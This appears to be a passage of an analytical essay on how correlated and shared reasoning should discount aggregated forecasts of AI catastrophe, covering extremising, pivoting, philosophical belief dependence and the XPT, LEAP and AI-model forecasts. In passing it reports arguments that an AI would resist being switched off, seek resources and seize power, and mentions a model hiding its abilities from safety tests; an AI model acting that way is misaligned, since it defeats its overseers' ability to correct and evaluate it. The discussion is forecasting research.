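So a moderate amount of overlap makes the final estimate more than 150 times as high as it would be if the forecasts were treated as independent. The same correction applies to alarming forecasts. If ten AI safety researchers' forecasts each doubled the reader's odds of catastrophe, treating them as independent would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 99%, while assuming a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to 42%.

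Even these corrected figures may be too generous, because a correlation doesn't describe everything about how people depend on one another. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a single forecaster, that each person says "low" with probability 0.8 if the world is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that all ten got their answer from one source, which is no better than a single forecaster, and a 90% chance that they worked separately. The correlation between any two of them is then only 0.1. The probability that all ten say "low" is

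if the world is safe: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.177

if it isn't: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.040

The likelihood ratio is about 4.4, which lowers the reader's estimate from 10% to 2.5%. A bell curve with the same correlation of 0.1 would have lowered it to 0.3%. If all 88 people said "low", the ratio would be 2, the same as for one person. Eighty-eight people working separately would almost certainly have included some who said "high", so a unanimous answer strongly suggests they weren't working separately. This extreme case doesn't describe the XPT's superforecasters, who disagreed a good deal, but it is a reason not to be impressed by a group with no dissenters.

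Combining forecasts is also of limited use when all the forecasters rely on published reasons. The earlier reader, who thought the arguments might support either 2% or 18%, could never go below 2%, even after hearing from a thousand good judges, because they would all be judging the same arguments. To get from 10% to 0.01%, the reader needs ten people who each have separate facts.

### Extremising

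When forecasters do have separate facts, averaging has the opposite fault and understates their combined evidence. Tetlock usually illustrates this with a meeting at which President Obama asks his advisers whether Osama bin Laden is living in a certain compound in Pakistan. In the version quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, each adviser puts the probability at 70%. If they all know the same things, the president should also say 70%. But if one has satellite images, another has a human source and a third has broken a code, he should be more confident than any of them.

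Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that how far the president should go above 70% is "mathematically indeterminate" until someone specifies how the advisers' information is related. For ten advisers who all started from even odds and now each say 70%, the formula for correlated opinions gives the president 70% if they all have the same information, 91% if the correlation between their opinions is 0.3, and 99.98% if they are independent.

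Satopää and colleagues explain this with a model in which the truth depends on the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces. If everybody sees the same ones, the average needs no extremising, and the less their evidence overlaps, the more it needs. When each forecaster uses the same amount of evidence and any two of them share a fraction λ of it, the typical amount of extremising is

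*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

where *N* is the number of forecasters, δ is the fraction of all the evidence that one of them uses, and δ′ is the fraction that they use between them. The first part is the effective number of opinions again, with shared evidence in place of correlated errors. Satopää and colleagues expect extremising to help more with large, expert and diverse groups, and less when people collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem.

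The model also assumes that the event has a 50% chance before anyone sees any evidence, which is harmless for many political questions but not for extinction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremising, usually described as a push towards 0% or 100%, is more precisely a push away from a prior probability, meaning the estimate people would give before they had any particular evidence. If the president's advisers had all started from 90%, then an adviser who says 70% has found evidence that bin Laden isn't there. If two advisers each say 70% based on separate evidence, the president's estimate should fall to 38%.

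For AI, the choice of starting point can reverse the result. In the table, each XPT median is treated as if two groups with separate evidence had both arrived at it.

| Starting point | Superforecasters' 0.38% becomes | AI experts' 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0015% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 13% | 91% |

To someone who starts at 0.01%, perhaps because no technology has ever killed everyone, a forecast of 0.38% suggests that the forecasters found evidence of danger. From a starting point of 1%, extremising lowers the superforecasters' forecast and raises the experts'. These results show that extremising a forecast of extinction requires choosing a probability before looking at the evidence, and the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what that probability should be. None of the results should be taken as an estimate of the risk.

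The Forecasting Research Institute's software includes an extremising rule that doesn't adjust for forecasters sharing the same reasons. According to R Documentation's *Neyman Aggregation (Extremized)*, the rule averages the forecasters' log odds (the logarithms of their odds) and multiplies the result by a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters. Log odds are zero at 50%, so the rule always pushes the forecast away from 50%. For 88 forecasters the factor is 1.72, which would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 0.007%. It would turn the experts' 3% into about 0.3%, which is lower than the superforecasters' original forecast. The institute was wise to report plain medians for the XPT.

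The rule gets its name and factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), but they recommend moving the average away from a known prior. They compare each method with someone who has all the experts' information, and work out what share of that person's improvement over the prior the method guarantees. This is the worst case when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps, as long as each new expert adds less than the one before. With seven experts, picking one at random guarantees 14% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 25%, and extremising away from the prior guarantees 31%. They also prove that no fixed amount of extremising works well both for experts with identical information and for experts with independent information.

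In one of their examples, no method of combining forecasts works. Two experts each see a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the two digits differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, and those forecasts reveal nothing about the digits, so the experts can find the answer only by telling each other what they saw. The debate about AI may have cases like this, such as a weakness in a company's security that matters only if its models have a certain ability.

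Extremising was a large part of how the Good Judgment Project won its tournament, but the project used it mainly on ordinary forecasters, whose combined accuracy it raised almost to the superforecasters' level. Tetlock told a later session of the same class that it is "typically not done on superforecaster forecasts", since superforecasters tend to know one another's arguments. Daniel Kahneman asked whether it would be better to keep superforecasters apart and extremise their separate answers. Tetlock replied that even combining several teams that communicated very little did not help much, and Mellers suggested that each team already knew much more than an ordinary one. Keeping forecasters apart also doesn't ensure that their reasons are independent, because they can still have read the same things.

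### From 20% to 7%

An argument about AI timelines shows how easily extremising can go wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, multiplies ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. The essay is about when such AI will arrive, but people could easily reason the same way about low forecasts of catastrophe.

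In an appendix, they ask the judges to imagine receiving ten essays that all put the probability at about 20%. They argue that the judges should go lower than 20% because the essays will draw on different sources and perspectives. They report that in the IARPA tournament an accurate algorithm would have cut a diverse group's 30% to 15% or 10%. They say that such ratios could turn 20% into 10% or 7%, apparently by applying the same fractions, a half and a third. An algorithm that works on odds would have cut 20% to about 5.5% or 2.7%, so their adjustment is cautious by the method's standards.

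The cut is justified if the essays contain separate evidence and that evidence lowers the reader's starting estimate. Suppose one essay reports unpublished data on chip factories, another on robotics and a third on planned regulation, and any one of them alone would move a reader from 50% to 20%. After reading all three, that reader should end up well below 20%. The cut would be double-counting if the ten writers had read the same few forecasts and settled near 20% because everybody else was near 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the essays will "undoubtedly" draw on different sources, but people entering the same competition are likely to have read much of the same material, including the judges' own published estimates, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

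They also undermine the 50% starting point in their next appendix. There they list 20 ways for the future to go without this kind of AI and two ways for it to arrive, and suggest that a neutral first guess might be 2 in 22, or 9%. (They admit that a different list could have given 91%.) A reader who starts at 9% and reads ten essays that each give a forecast of 20% has received ten reports of evidence *for* early AI. The amount of extremising that lowers 20% to 10% when the starting point is 50% raises it to 30% when the starting point is 9%.

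They also argue that, before reading any informative essay, readers should expect it to make them more confident. This is true, but the possible changes to their estimates must average out to zero, as they did for the reader who consulted one forecaster, so expecting new information is no reason to lower an estimate in advance.

It is also hard to know how much to extremise. Researchers normally choose the amount that would have worked best on past forecasts. Tetlock had hundreds of resolved questions and thousands of forecasters, but nobody has a set of resolved questions about AI catastrophes or about transformative technologies twenty years away. An amount that suited strangers forecasting elections could be far too large for people who read one another's essays.

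Sanders' record includes a small example of hidden overlap. He lists winnings of about $4,200 from a 2022 "Hybrid Persuasion-Forecasting Tournament" on existential risks, which was evidently the XPT. A reader who treats an XPT median and Sanders' essay as separate evidence for caution about AI timelines is probably counting part of his opinion twice.

### Taking out what everyone knows

Researchers can try to measure how much information people share by asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the average of everybody else's. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, by the decision researchers Asa Palley and Jack Soll, describes a method called pivoting that uses both numbers.

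Suppose the true value of something is 80. Everyone has read the same report, which suggests 60, and has done equally good research of their own, which on average suggests 80. People split the difference, so their average estimate is 70. When they predict what others will say, they assume that other people's research found roughly what they themselves now believe, which is 70 on average. They expect others to split the difference between that and the report's 60, so their average prediction is 65. The gap between 70 and 65 shows that private research points higher than the shared report. In its simplest form, pivoting adds this gap to the average estimate, giving 75, which halves the error. Rilling proposes a larger correction.

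The XPT collected both kinds of number, because reciprocal scoring required participants to predict one another's forecasts. Pivoting might therefore look like a ready-made way to remove the double weight on shared reasons. It would face at least three difficulties:

- In experiments with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that it helped most when the true value was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. With tiny probabilities it can give nonsense. If forecasters average 0.4% and predict that others will average 1%, the pivoted estimate is −0.2%. Working in log odds would avoid negative numbers, but researchers would have to test that version separately.
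- It needs people to predict others' answers from their own information. XPT participants had spent months reading their teammates' forecasts, so many of their predictions were probably memories. If everyone knows the actual average, the gap is zero and pivoting changes nothing.
- It assumes that people interpret shared information in the same way. The superforecasters and the AI experts read the same arguments and drew different conclusions, and a gap caused by different methods would look like private knowledge.

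The psychologist Drazen Prelec and his colleagues developed a related method that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer. Many people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes because it is the city they have heard of. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people don't. If 35% of a group say no, but the group predicts on average that only 25% will, then "no" is more popular than expected, and the method correctly chooses it even though the majority said yes.

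This works because only the people who know the answer can see why others answer differently. Some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows in that way whether AI will cause extinction. Researchers could instead ask whether the risk is above 1%, but by the end of the second study each side could fairly describe the other's arguments and thought it understood the other's mistake. Members of a small group with a strange belief also usually know that the belief is unusual, even when it is false. The method would need a question on which one side has information that the other lacks. A nearer-term question, such as whether AI companies' safety tests would detect a model that was hiding its abilities, might come closer.

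A simpler remedy is to collect forecasts before people see anyone else's. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes experiments with Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. When the researchers restricted what randomly selected users could see of other forecasts, the consensus became more accurate, and Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. The XPT's first round was also blind, with medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Those figures are better than the final ones for counting opinions, but the final ones may be better as a single well-informed estimate, since discussion gave people facts they had missed. Even the first-round forecasts weren't fully independent, because people who forecast alone may have read the same books.

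### Do the numbers count at all?

Philosophers have argued about whether an opinion that depends completely on another can ever add support. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* begins with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give another. The majority seems a good reason to side with Beth and Chad, until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth.

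Most philosophers conclude that Chad's answer adds no evidence. Elga calls the general principle "completely uncontroversial". Jennifer Lackey disputes it, and Barnett sets out her reasons. Chad may have checked Beth's working before he copied it, and a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Or he may have checked only that Beth is good at logic, which is still useful evidence if the student wasn't sure of her ability. And if Chad would have copied anybody, however bad at logic, he is irrational and not really the equal of the other two, so the case doesn't test the principle.

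For example, suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that Beth is a strong logician, who would be right 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that she is guessing between two answers, so her answer would be 78% likely to be right. Suppose also that Chad would copy a strong logician 90% of the time and a guesser 30% of the time. Learning that he copied Beth raises the chance that she is strong to 87.5%, and the chance that her answer is right to 85%. Further careful copiers could raise the chance that her answer is right towards 90% but never above, because even a strong logician is wrong 10% of the time.

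Superforecasters who endorse a shared argument are in a similar position to Chad. If dozens of them examined and accepted the claim that AI would struggle to reach people in remote places, the claim is more likely to be true than if one person had made it. But their endorsement can't give the claim more weight than it would have if we were certain it was true.

Goldman's example of a guru with blindly obedient followers suggests that the number of believers doesn't matter. David Coady makes a related case against him, a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who hold a view. He accepts that Goldman is partly right, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain why. In a cascade, people give their opinions in turn, and each can hear the earlier ones. If the first two say "low", a third person whose own evidence weakly suggests "high" may sensibly conclude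 that two pieces of evidence outweigh one, and say "low" as well. Everyone after that is in the same position, so although they all behave reasonably, eighty opinions contain little more information than the first two.

Barnett agrees with Lackey that careful copying can add support but defends the traditional principle with an imagined case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements. Millions of other people judge by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. A chicken walks past, and Dawn says it is female while the millions say it is male. An onlooker should put the chance that it is male at 50%, because each method counts as one opinion, however many people use it.

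If the 88 XPT superforecasters mostly reasoned from how slowly the world has changed in the past, and the 29 AI experts mostly from theories about what very capable AI would do, then the reliability of each method for this kind of question matters more than the number of people who used it, as in Barnett's example of the chicken experts. Extra people do still help, because real forecasters, unlike Barnett's imaginary ones, make individual mistakes in applying a method, and combining their forecasts helps to cancel these out.

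Barnett's general test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. If learning Beth's answer lets the student predict Chad's with certainty, Chad's adds nothing. When forecasters are only partly dependent, the observer has to assume a particular answer is true before applying the test, because reliable people also tend to agree by being right. Someone who has read ten superforecasters' rationales can suppose that AI *is* on course to cause extinction, and ask whether an eleventh superforecaster would still say "under 1%". If the eleventh almost certainly would, that forecast adds very little. Similarly, a reader of ten alarmed specialists should suppose that AI is harmless, and ask whether the next specialist would be alarmed anyway.

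## How much do the forecasters' reasons overlap?

During the XPT, teams of participants wrote summaries of their members' arguments about AI. Hadshar lists the main arguments and quotes from nine teams. The quotations show which arguments recurred across teams, but not how many people relied on each one.

### What the teams wrote

The most common argument for a low estimate of extinction risk was that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Seven of the nine teams made some version of it. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, while the XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Another compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they are no threat to it.

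Five teams raised doubts that current methods would produce human-level AI without a new breakthrough, and four complained about the poor record of earlier predictions. Participants also expected people to fight back, governments to regulate AI, and operators to keep it away from critical systems. Some thought an AI would have no ill intent. One team suggested that an AI might see humans as ants, or as a useful resource.

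On the other side, five teams raised the possibility that AI would speed up its own improvement. Some participants argued that an AI would stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. It might also destroy something people need as a side effect, for example by reducing the oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding. The teams listed many ways AI could kill people, including engineered diseases, nuclear war, self-replicating nanobots and attacks on supply chains.

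### Separate facts or one assumption?

Five arguments for a low estimate are better than one only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. One way to check is to suppose that AI will go from human level to far beyond it within a few weeks, and see which arguments this would weaken.

| Argument for a low estimate | What it rests on | If AI improved suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will come late | Failed predictions, doubts about current methods | Mostly unaffected |
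| Killing everyone is hard | Where people live | Weaker, since AI might invent new weapons |
| People would fight back | The armed forces of several countries | Much weaker |
| People would regulate AI and keep control of it | The expectation that they will see the danger in time | Much weaker |
| AI would have no ill intent | A view of what AI systems are like | Unaffected |

Resistance and regulation look like two safeguards, but both need time to work. Treating them as independent can make the risk look much too small. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI improves gradually, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of preventing a disaster. If AI improves suddenly, each has only a 10% chance. Overall, each fails 26% of the time, so someone who multiplies 26% by 26% will conclude that both fail about 7% of the time. The right figure is 17%, because a sudden advance would probably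 defeat both:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.17

The same mistake can inflate a high estimate. Most of the ways of killing people that the teams list require an AI that pursues its goals ruthlessly. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an AI, and that an engineered disease and an attack on supply chains would each cause a disaster with probability 90% if AI is ruthless and 10% if it isn't. Each disaster is then 26% likely. Treating them as independent gives a 45% chance of at least one, but the right figure is 35%. The teams also list nuclear war started by armed forces that adopt AI without understanding it, which doesn't require a ruthless AI and so is a separate reason for concern.

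The argument about ill intent has a different problem, because few worried specialists disagree with it. An AI that removed oxygen from the air to protect metal would kill people without wishing them harm.

Events since 2022 also suggest that the arguments for low estimates don't all depend on one assumption, because they have affected those arguments differently. The argument that advanced AI will arrive late is weaker now that, as Todd found, superforecasters and AI experts have both underestimated recent progress. The argument that regulation will reduce the risk is perhaps a little stronger, because the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The argument that remote populations, such as people in the Sahara, would be hard to reach is as strong as it was.

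The low estimates therefore seem to rest on about three separate reasons: the late arrival of advanced AI, the difficulty of killing everyone, and a pace of change that gives people time to respond. The pace matters a great deal, since LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe this century was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. Even the argument about remote populations wasn't wholly separate, because one team combined it with the base rate (how often such disasters have happened before), the usual reason for expecting the future to resemble the past.

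### Who took part, and who stayed

The XPT's organisers recruited experts through existential-risk organisations, university departments and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They chose 80 from hundreds of applicants. According to the tournament's report, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures cover all the experts, including those who specialised in climate and nuclear weapons.

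Such ties can weaken the experts' forecasts as evidence in two ways. If worry about AI draws people into the movement, recruiting experts from it will raise their median forecast. People who go to the same meetups also tend to read the same books, so their agreement is weaker confirmation even if the books are right.

LEAP provides a partial check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 28% of its respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When the researchers gave these respondents less weight, to match their share of the invitations, the results hardly changed. But the first three surveys asked about AI's progress and adoption, and these respondents may differ from other experts much more about catastrophe. People from the leading AI companies made up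 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. They have seen the most advanced systems and may expect faster progress, so having too few of them could lower the estimates.

Superforecasters have a different selection problem. Few of them can have stayed out of LEAP because of their opinions about AI, since 60 of the 67 invited took part, compared with only 57 of about 1,640 people approached as AI industry experts. However, they earned the title on short-run questions, where expecting little change is usually a good strategy, and that habit would lower their median. They are also a small community and discuss forecasts with one another. In the study that followed the XPT, both camps expected to change their estimates if people like themselves did, so opinions within each community may well move together.

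Members of a close-knit group can still disagree, though. Samotsvety (2024), the forecasting team with an excellent record, published its members' separate estimates of the chance that AI would contribute to about a million deaths, apparently within ten years. The six estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which differ by up to a factor of 40 even though the members had worked together and knew one another's methods.

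About half of the XPT's experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Both the AI experts and the superforecasters who answered the closing survey had lower median forecasts than their whole groups. This suggests that the people who left were, if anything, more worried, though answering the survey is only a rough sign of having stayed. It is also some evidence against the idea that dropout raised the experts' median because those willing to persist with a long and unusual tournament were unusually open to strange ideas, including AI extinction.

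The published medians probably include forecasts from people who left the tournament, since the extinction figure covers 29 of the 32 AI experts. Anyone who left early stopped revising, and because the experts' forecasts fell during the tournament, some of these older forecasts may be raising the median. They are less well informed than the others but more independent, since the people who made them had heard less from other participants.

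### People who haven't met the argument

Some AI researchers give a low estimate without knowing the main argument for a high one. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, after emailing about 1,090 people. The survey asked how familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the argument that AI would seek resources and resist being switched off whatever its goals. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had at most heard the name.

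Field describes two clusters of opinion. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can always turn off. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The evidence is a set of correlations between answers, some only a little above 0.25, so these are tendencies rather than sharply divided camps. The correlations do suggest that one person's reasons overlap somewhat. Someone who says that AI will have no goals, that we can always turn it off and that people overstate the danger may be expressing a single opinion in three ways.

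Experts who knew less about safety research were less worried, and Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That is possible, but the link is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Much of this correlation could come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the concepts and were far more worried than everyone else.

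People can also know an argument without knowing its name. Of the experts, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least 14% must have reached a similar conclusion some other way.

Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This counts against the idea that sceptics would worry if they heard the argument. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of an argument that some people take months to absorb.

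If a researcher hasn't heard the argument and puts the risk at 2%, that estimate is no evidence about the argument, because the researcher would have said 2% whether the argument was good or bad. The estimate can still be evidence about other things the researcher knows, such as how AI systems behave in practice and how often they fail. A reader who has studied the argument and thinks it should multiply the odds of catastrophe by four can start from the 2% and raise the odds from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%.

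A researcher who knows the argument well may also say 2%, but that number already includes their judgement of the argument, so a reader who multiplied it by four would be counting the argument twice. A reader may therefore need to treat the same number from two researchers differently, and surveys that collect only numbers don't show which treatment is right. The XPT's superforecasters had heard the argument by the end of the tournament, so their 0.38% includes their judgement of it. The AI Impacts surveys presumably include both researchers who know the argument and researchers who don't.

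The same applies to high estimates. Safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less than their colleagues about some technical parts of machine learning. If a safety researcher doesn't know about a practical obstacle that could stop an AI from seizing power, their 30% forecast of catastrophe isn't evidence that the obstacle would fail.

### Four AI models

AI models might seem to offer a fresh opinion, since they don't socialize with the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, collects the models' forecasts of catastrophes. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the Outlook uses the four eligible models that score best on an index of general ability, with only one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus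 5.

The four models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with a range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two. Since neither of those can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%, so three of the four forecasts must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of any of the others, including the other Anthropic model's.

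Three similar answers only weakly confirm a fourth if the models learned about the subject from the same essays, surveys and tournament results. If the four models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, for example, their answers together are worth about 1.4 independent opinions.

The table compares their forecasts with earlier human ones. The definitions are close but not identical.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
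|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The models' figures are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts at all three dates. This may be a coincidence, or similar reasoning may have produced both sets of figures. But the experts' figures have been public since 2023, so the models may have learned them in training. Until the cause is known, a reader who has already taken account of the experts' 12% shouldn't treat the models' 12.3% as independent evidence.

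Researchers can test AI models for this kind of copying more easily than they can test people. They could give a model a briefing with a false figure for the XPT experts' forecast, such as 1%, and see how far the model's own forecast moves. A more expensive test would be to train a model on text without published forecasts of AI risk and ask it the same questions.

The institute's case for listening to the models is partly that an AI model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the difference between AI and skilled humans is too small to detect statistically. Alexander adds that the AI forecasters that match top humans are usually specialised systems, and that general models are about six months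 behind.

Parity means that human and AI forecasters make errors of similar size, but these may or may not be the same errors. Two pupils who both score 80% may have got different questions wrong, in which case comparing their answers is useful, or they may have made identical mistakes. Human and AI forecasters have made similar mistakes about AI progress. Alexander writes that the best of both have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

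The AI models' parity with superforecasters on ordinary questions also doesn't support the superforecasters' low figures in particular. The four models' forecast for 2050 is about eight times the one the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022. Four years of news may account for some of that difference, but people who trust superforecasters because of their record on ordinary questions now have to explain why they don't trust AI models with a similar record.

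### Are surveys and tournaments separate evidence?

The results of the XPT, LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys influence one another, even though the three used different methods and mostly different people. One XPT team supported its forecast by saying that most experts expected artificial general intelligence within one to three decades, and another by saying that many experts thought current methods would fall short. Claims of the first kind usually come from surveys, so the XPT's forecasts may already reflect some survey results.

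Published numbers then reach the next set of forecasters. IDM's report on the study in which 272 experts rated AI risks gave the XPT's estimate of extinction as 3%, which is the experts' figure, not the superforecasters'. Anyone who reads such an article before answering a survey already has a number in mind. The XPT's reciprocal scoring also gave participants a reason to find out what others thought, because it rewarded them for predicting one another's answers.

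Organisers can also introduce a shared error. LEAP gives all its panellists the same background information, and its researchers acknowledge that this makes the forecasts less independent. For a question about what share of American work hours would involve generative AI, they told panellists that the current figure was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a study, and a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Hundreds of people therefore started from a figure that was probably about half what it should have been, and averaging their answers couldn't remove the error.

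The AI Impacts surveys overlap least with the other two. Most of their respondents have no obvious connection to forecasting tournaments, and even those who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 5%. But people who have read nothing about a subject are independent partly because they are uninformed, and the best-informed forecasters have mostly read one another's work. It seems reasonable to count AI Impacts as one line of evidence and to treat the XPT and LEAP as two samples of one long argument among people who know the literature.

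### What would measure the overlap

*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticises published forecasts for rarely helping readers improve their own understanding of the world. Without the reasons, readers also can't check how much they overlap. Even a few lines of explanation can help, as Samotsvety's page shows. One member gave superintelligent AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did and 20% if it didn't, which implies an overall risk of 40%, the highest of the six estimates. Another admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested taking the geometric average, which is 2%. Readers who saw only the final numbers could not have known that the 40% depends on a particular view of when superintelligence will arrive, or that the 2% is a compromise between one person's estimates, which differed by a factor of a hundred.

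LEAP has far more material, with participants writing 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three surveys, over 600,000 of them by experts and superforecasters. The ninth survey collected rationales about catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes only the main arguments on each side, not how many people used each one. If 80% of those with low estimates were relying on smaller disasters to prompt protective rules, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than if 20% were.

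Researchers could produce such counts by listing arguments and having two people independently mark which ones appear in each rationale. They could then check whether forecasters who share more arguments also give closer numbers. Researchers have already used software to analyse top forecasters' explanations for features such as the use of base rates, so software could do some of this work. The marking would still need care, because forecasters can list an argument where a reader wouldn't expect it. For example, one XPT team put the idea that AI might cool the planet to suit its computers under arguments for a *low* estimate.

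Even perfect coding of the rationales wouldn't fully show why forecasters answered as they did. LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words per answer, too few to cover everything that influenced them. LEAP also awards prizes for the best rationales, so some people may write down the arguments that sound most convincing instead of the ones that convinced them. The rationales are useful for measuring how much forecasters' reasons overlap, but they don't yet provide that measurement.

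Comparing people's forecasts from before and after they read one another's views would help reveal what their rationales leave out. The XPT collected both sets of forecasts, as did *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose 272 experts saw their peers' reasoning between rounds. A better design would have forecasters answer alone, then show a random half of them other people's arguments without the numbers, and the rest the numbers without the arguments. If the arguments changed people's forecasts, they contained something new to those people. If the numbers alone did, later agreement would partly be deference and should get less weight.

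LEAP could run this experiment on its existing panel, and could also ask panellists which published forecasts they had seen. Sarma and colleagues think its repeated surveys of the same people may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. As LEAP's shorter-run questions resolve, researchers will be able to calculate how closely forecasters' errors match, and check whether people who give the same reasons make the same mistakes. That would replace guesses about the correlation with a measured figure for forecasts of AI progress, but researchers would still have to assume that forecasts of catastrophe overlap to a similar degree.
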